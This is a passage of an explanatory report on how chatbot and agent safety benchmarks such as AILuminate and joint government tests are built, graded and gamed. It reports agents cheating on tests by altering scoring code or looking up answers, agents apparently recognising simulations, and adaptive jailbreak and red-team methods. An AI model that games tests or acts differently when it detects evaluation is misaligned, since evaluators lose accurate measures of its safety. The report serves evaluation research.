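Ghosh and colleagues include this problem in their checklist. One remedy they list is to confirm with the provider's engineers that nobody will record the prompts, which still relies on the provider's word. MLCommons also refuses to run tests on demand, which limits how often a provider can see the prompts or try variants, and it keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

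Reserve prompts can show whether a chatbot has learned the old ones. In the example, a chatbot that had learned half the old prompts would score 1.5% on the full old set and about 3% on 1,000 fresh prompts. With a standard error of about 0.55 points, a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. But the test also gives the provider the fresh prompts, so the evaluator has to keep buying more. The evaluator can avoid this problem when a model's weights are downloadable, by running the model on its own computers.

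*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that AILuminate keeps its grader confidential because a developer with a copy could block every reply the grader flags and get a perfect score. This filter would make the product safer by removing all the harm the grader detects, but the test could no longer measure the remaining harm, because all of it would be of the kind the grader misses.

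### Rules, sponsors and the cost of secrecy

MLCommons's rules prohibit developers from tuning their systems to the test. A developer may not study the hazard categories and train its chatbot to selectively refuse questions about them. If a developer advertises a system's results, that system must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one tested, so the developer may not submit a more cautious version just for the test. MLCommons checks compliance through technical measures and periodic declarations from developers. It can publicly correct the record, restrict the use of its trademarks or ban a system permanently, even for an accidental breach.

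The rule about system prompts is clear, and an evaluator could check it by testing the public product. The rule about selective refusal is much vaguer, because ordinary safety training also teaches chatbots to refuse harmful requests about those subjects. AILuminate does not test whether chatbots refuse harmless requests as well.

MLCommons has close ties to the industry it grades. Companies that sponsored AILuminate could have their systems included in the first results, alongside systems from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) identifies Peter Mattson as the founder and president of MLCommons, and Ghosh's paper lists him as a Google employee. Its other authors include staff from Meta, NVIDIA and Intel, as well as many academics.

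This differs from one developer hiring its own evaluator. MLCommons' board includes academics and both small and large companies, and anyone can join the working group. Rival firms have reason to object if the test favours a competitor, but less reason if it is easy for all of them. A scale that compares chatbots with other chatbots can also give good grades across the industry even if none of them is safe enough. Neither weakness is evidence that sponsors influenced any grade.

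Secrecy makes such suspicions harder to settle. Outsiders cannot reproduce a score, measure how often the grader errs on a particular chatbot, or check whether the official prompts are really harmful. The public prompts give some idea of what the official ones are like, but no information about the grader. People outside the working group could check both the official prompts and the grader in a confidential review.

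McGregor and colleagues assess the benchmark's durability most favourably. They scored 26 benchmarks from 0 to 100 on several kinds of reliability. AILuminate scored 75 for longevity, or how well a benchmark resists wearing out. The next best scored 52, and none of the others scored more than 28. But the researchers calculated these scores by counting protective measures and weighting them by expert opinion, without checking whether the benchmark's results stayed accurate. They also accepted developers' statements about their own practices without proof. McGregor is an author of both papers. Other benchmarks scored low partly because academic researchers usually publish their prompts so that others can repeat the work.

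### Joint tests by government institutes

Government bodies have published more detail about their graders' errors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, connects public bodies from Singapore, Japan, the UK, the European Union and elsewhere. In its first exercise, in November 2024, the network ran general benchmarks such as mathematics questions on one Llama model, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute. The second and third exercises tested safety, and people checked the graders.

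| | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|
| What the grader read | Single replies from chatbots | Full records of agents using software tools |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Systems tested | 2 | 2 |
| Graders | 1 | 2 |
| Disagreement with people | Up to 18.9%, depending on language | 15% to 36% for one grader, 23% to 41% for the other |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second exercise. The institutes took 400 prompts from AILuminate and about 300 from two other collections, translated them and had native speakers check the translations. The grader and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. They disagreed on 5% or less in each of the other four languages, including English.

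These errors are large compared with the rates the test was measuring. Human labelers judged an average of 15% of one chatbot's replies and 26% of the other's to be unacceptable.

The most common cause was a reply that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content, which the grader often accepted. Zhou, Feng and their colleagues produced a similar weakness by adding refusals to harmful replies, but here the chatbots wrote the warnings themselves, which is good evidence that the problem affects ordinary tests.

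Some disagreements were about the standard itself. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about using it for a DNA test. The chatbot explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The grader accepted this as factual, while the human reviewer thought the detail encouraged the user. Local law can also affect what counts as harmful. The Canadian team, which reviewed the Cantonese replies, pointed out that T. S. Eliot's poems are out of copyright in Canada, so a prompt meant to test copyright violation was harmless there.

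The differences between languages are rough estimates for similar reasons. Each institute labelled its own languages, often with few reviewers, and the Cantonese testing covered only part of the test. A stricter team would disagree more often with a lenient grader, even if the grader were equally good in every language.

### Agents were harder to grade

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language about fraud and leaks of private information. The tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage. Some tasks were malicious, and others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a hidden instruction in a file. An agent that refused a harmless task failed it, so refusing everything would not have earned a high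 score.

On average, the two graders disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that such graders cannot yet reliably replace human reviewers of agents. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The weaker grader officially supported only English, which may explain some of its errors. Both graders were too lenient in most languages, but stricter than the reviewers in Mandarin.

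Grading is difficult partly because harm can occur midway through a task. Some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user for more information. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while the graders sometimes passed it because the agent hadn't finished. In another case, a grader detected that an agent had started the task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

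After the second exercise, reviewers asked the organisers to keep the graders' verdicts out of the main labelling sheet so that the verdicts would not influence them. The organisers did this in the third exercise, so the higher disagreement may come partly from reviewers judging more independently, as well as from harder material. The tasks, tested models and graders also changed, so comparing the two exercises cannot show how much harder agents are to grade.

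### Reading the whole transcript

An agent can reach a correct final answer by cheating, and the answer alone may not show it. The US standards institute, NIST, describes cheating in agent tests on a 2025 web page, including models that altered the scoring code, looked up the answers online or found the solution in a project's later history. When the company Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosted many benchmarks, models' scores fell by about 15%.

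NIST defines cheating by what the evaluator meant to measure, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or understood that it was doing something wrong. If an agent finds an unintended solution, the score no longer measures what the evaluator thinks it does. A loophole can also penalise models that follow the spirit of the instructions.

Seah and colleagues recommend recording an agent's reasoning and judging the steps it takes as well as the result, because the reasoning may be unsafe even when the outcome is harmless. In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, reviewers looked for patterns such as repetitive searching, giving up, invented facts, badly formed tool commands and broken files in the test environment. Reviewers can use such a list to separate agents that declined a task from those that tried and failed. Both would otherwise count as harmless, but those that tried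 and failed could become dangerous once their skills improved.

The fraud and leak transcripts also contained at least seven English cases in which an agent seemed to know it was in a simulation. One created a false identity as instructed, while advising people to use such simulations responsibly. Its behaviour there may not predict what it would do with real tools. A grader that reads only the final answer would probably miss signs that the agent had recognised the simulation.

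### Testers who change their approach

With a fixed question bank, every chatbot gets the same questions, which makes scores comparable. A red-team exercise produces less comparable results but is meant to find more harm. Testers read each reply, judge where the safeguards are weak and choose the next request accordingly. Tuning a system to known questions helps it less here, because the questions depend on its answers.

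In a pilot study within the AILuminate project, the company PRISM Eval built a program that revised its requests according to how a model had responded. Ghosh and colleagues report that the requests' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Repetition alone cannot explain this rise, because five independent attempts with an 8% chance each would succeed at least once only 34% of the time. The results are preliminary and come from the company developing the tool.

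Human judgement helps even without this kind of feedback. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared expert-built jailbreaks with random combinations of the same ingredients, all fixed in advance. The experts found roughly ten times as many jailbreaks that worked reliably on the two weaker of four leading systems, but neither approach found any on the two stronger ones. The experts' extra successes were mostly in areas where random search also worked, so a fixed test can show where a system is weak while greatly understating how weak it is.

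Fixed attacks also reveal much that ordinary prompts miss. MLCommons reports that none of 39 models scored as well on the draft jailbreak test as on the ordinary safety test. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) argues that single-message benchmarks, including AILuminate, understate the risk that builds up over a conversation. Cisco sells AI security products, but its argument is consistent with the results for the older Chinese models, which refused far fewer risky questions when these followed a conversation history.

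Red-teamers still need an accurate count of what they have found. If the same grader marks their results, it may pass a harmful reply as safe and lead them to abandon an approach that worked. People therefore have to read some of the replies marked safe. In a small example, *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) had three people review 76 replies that a grader had marked safe and 76 that it had marked unsafe. On average, they judged 1.7% of the replies marked safe to be harmful and 11.3% of those marked unsafe to be harmless.

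Even a 1.7% error rate among replies marked safe can mean that a grader misses a large share of the harmful ones, because most replies in a safety test are marked safe. If the grader's error rates held in a test of 1,000 replies with 950 marked safe, it would have passed about 16 harmful replies and correctly flagged about 44, missing more than a quarter of the harmful replies. The sample had only 76 replies, so the true rate could also be several times higher.

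A red team's success rate is harder to interpret than a benchmark score because it depends on the testers' skill, their time and which approaches they abandoned. Two teams could report quite different rates for the same chatbot. An evaluator can use a fixed bank of fresh prompts to estimate how often a chatbot fails on a defined set of requests, and a red team to find failures outside that set.
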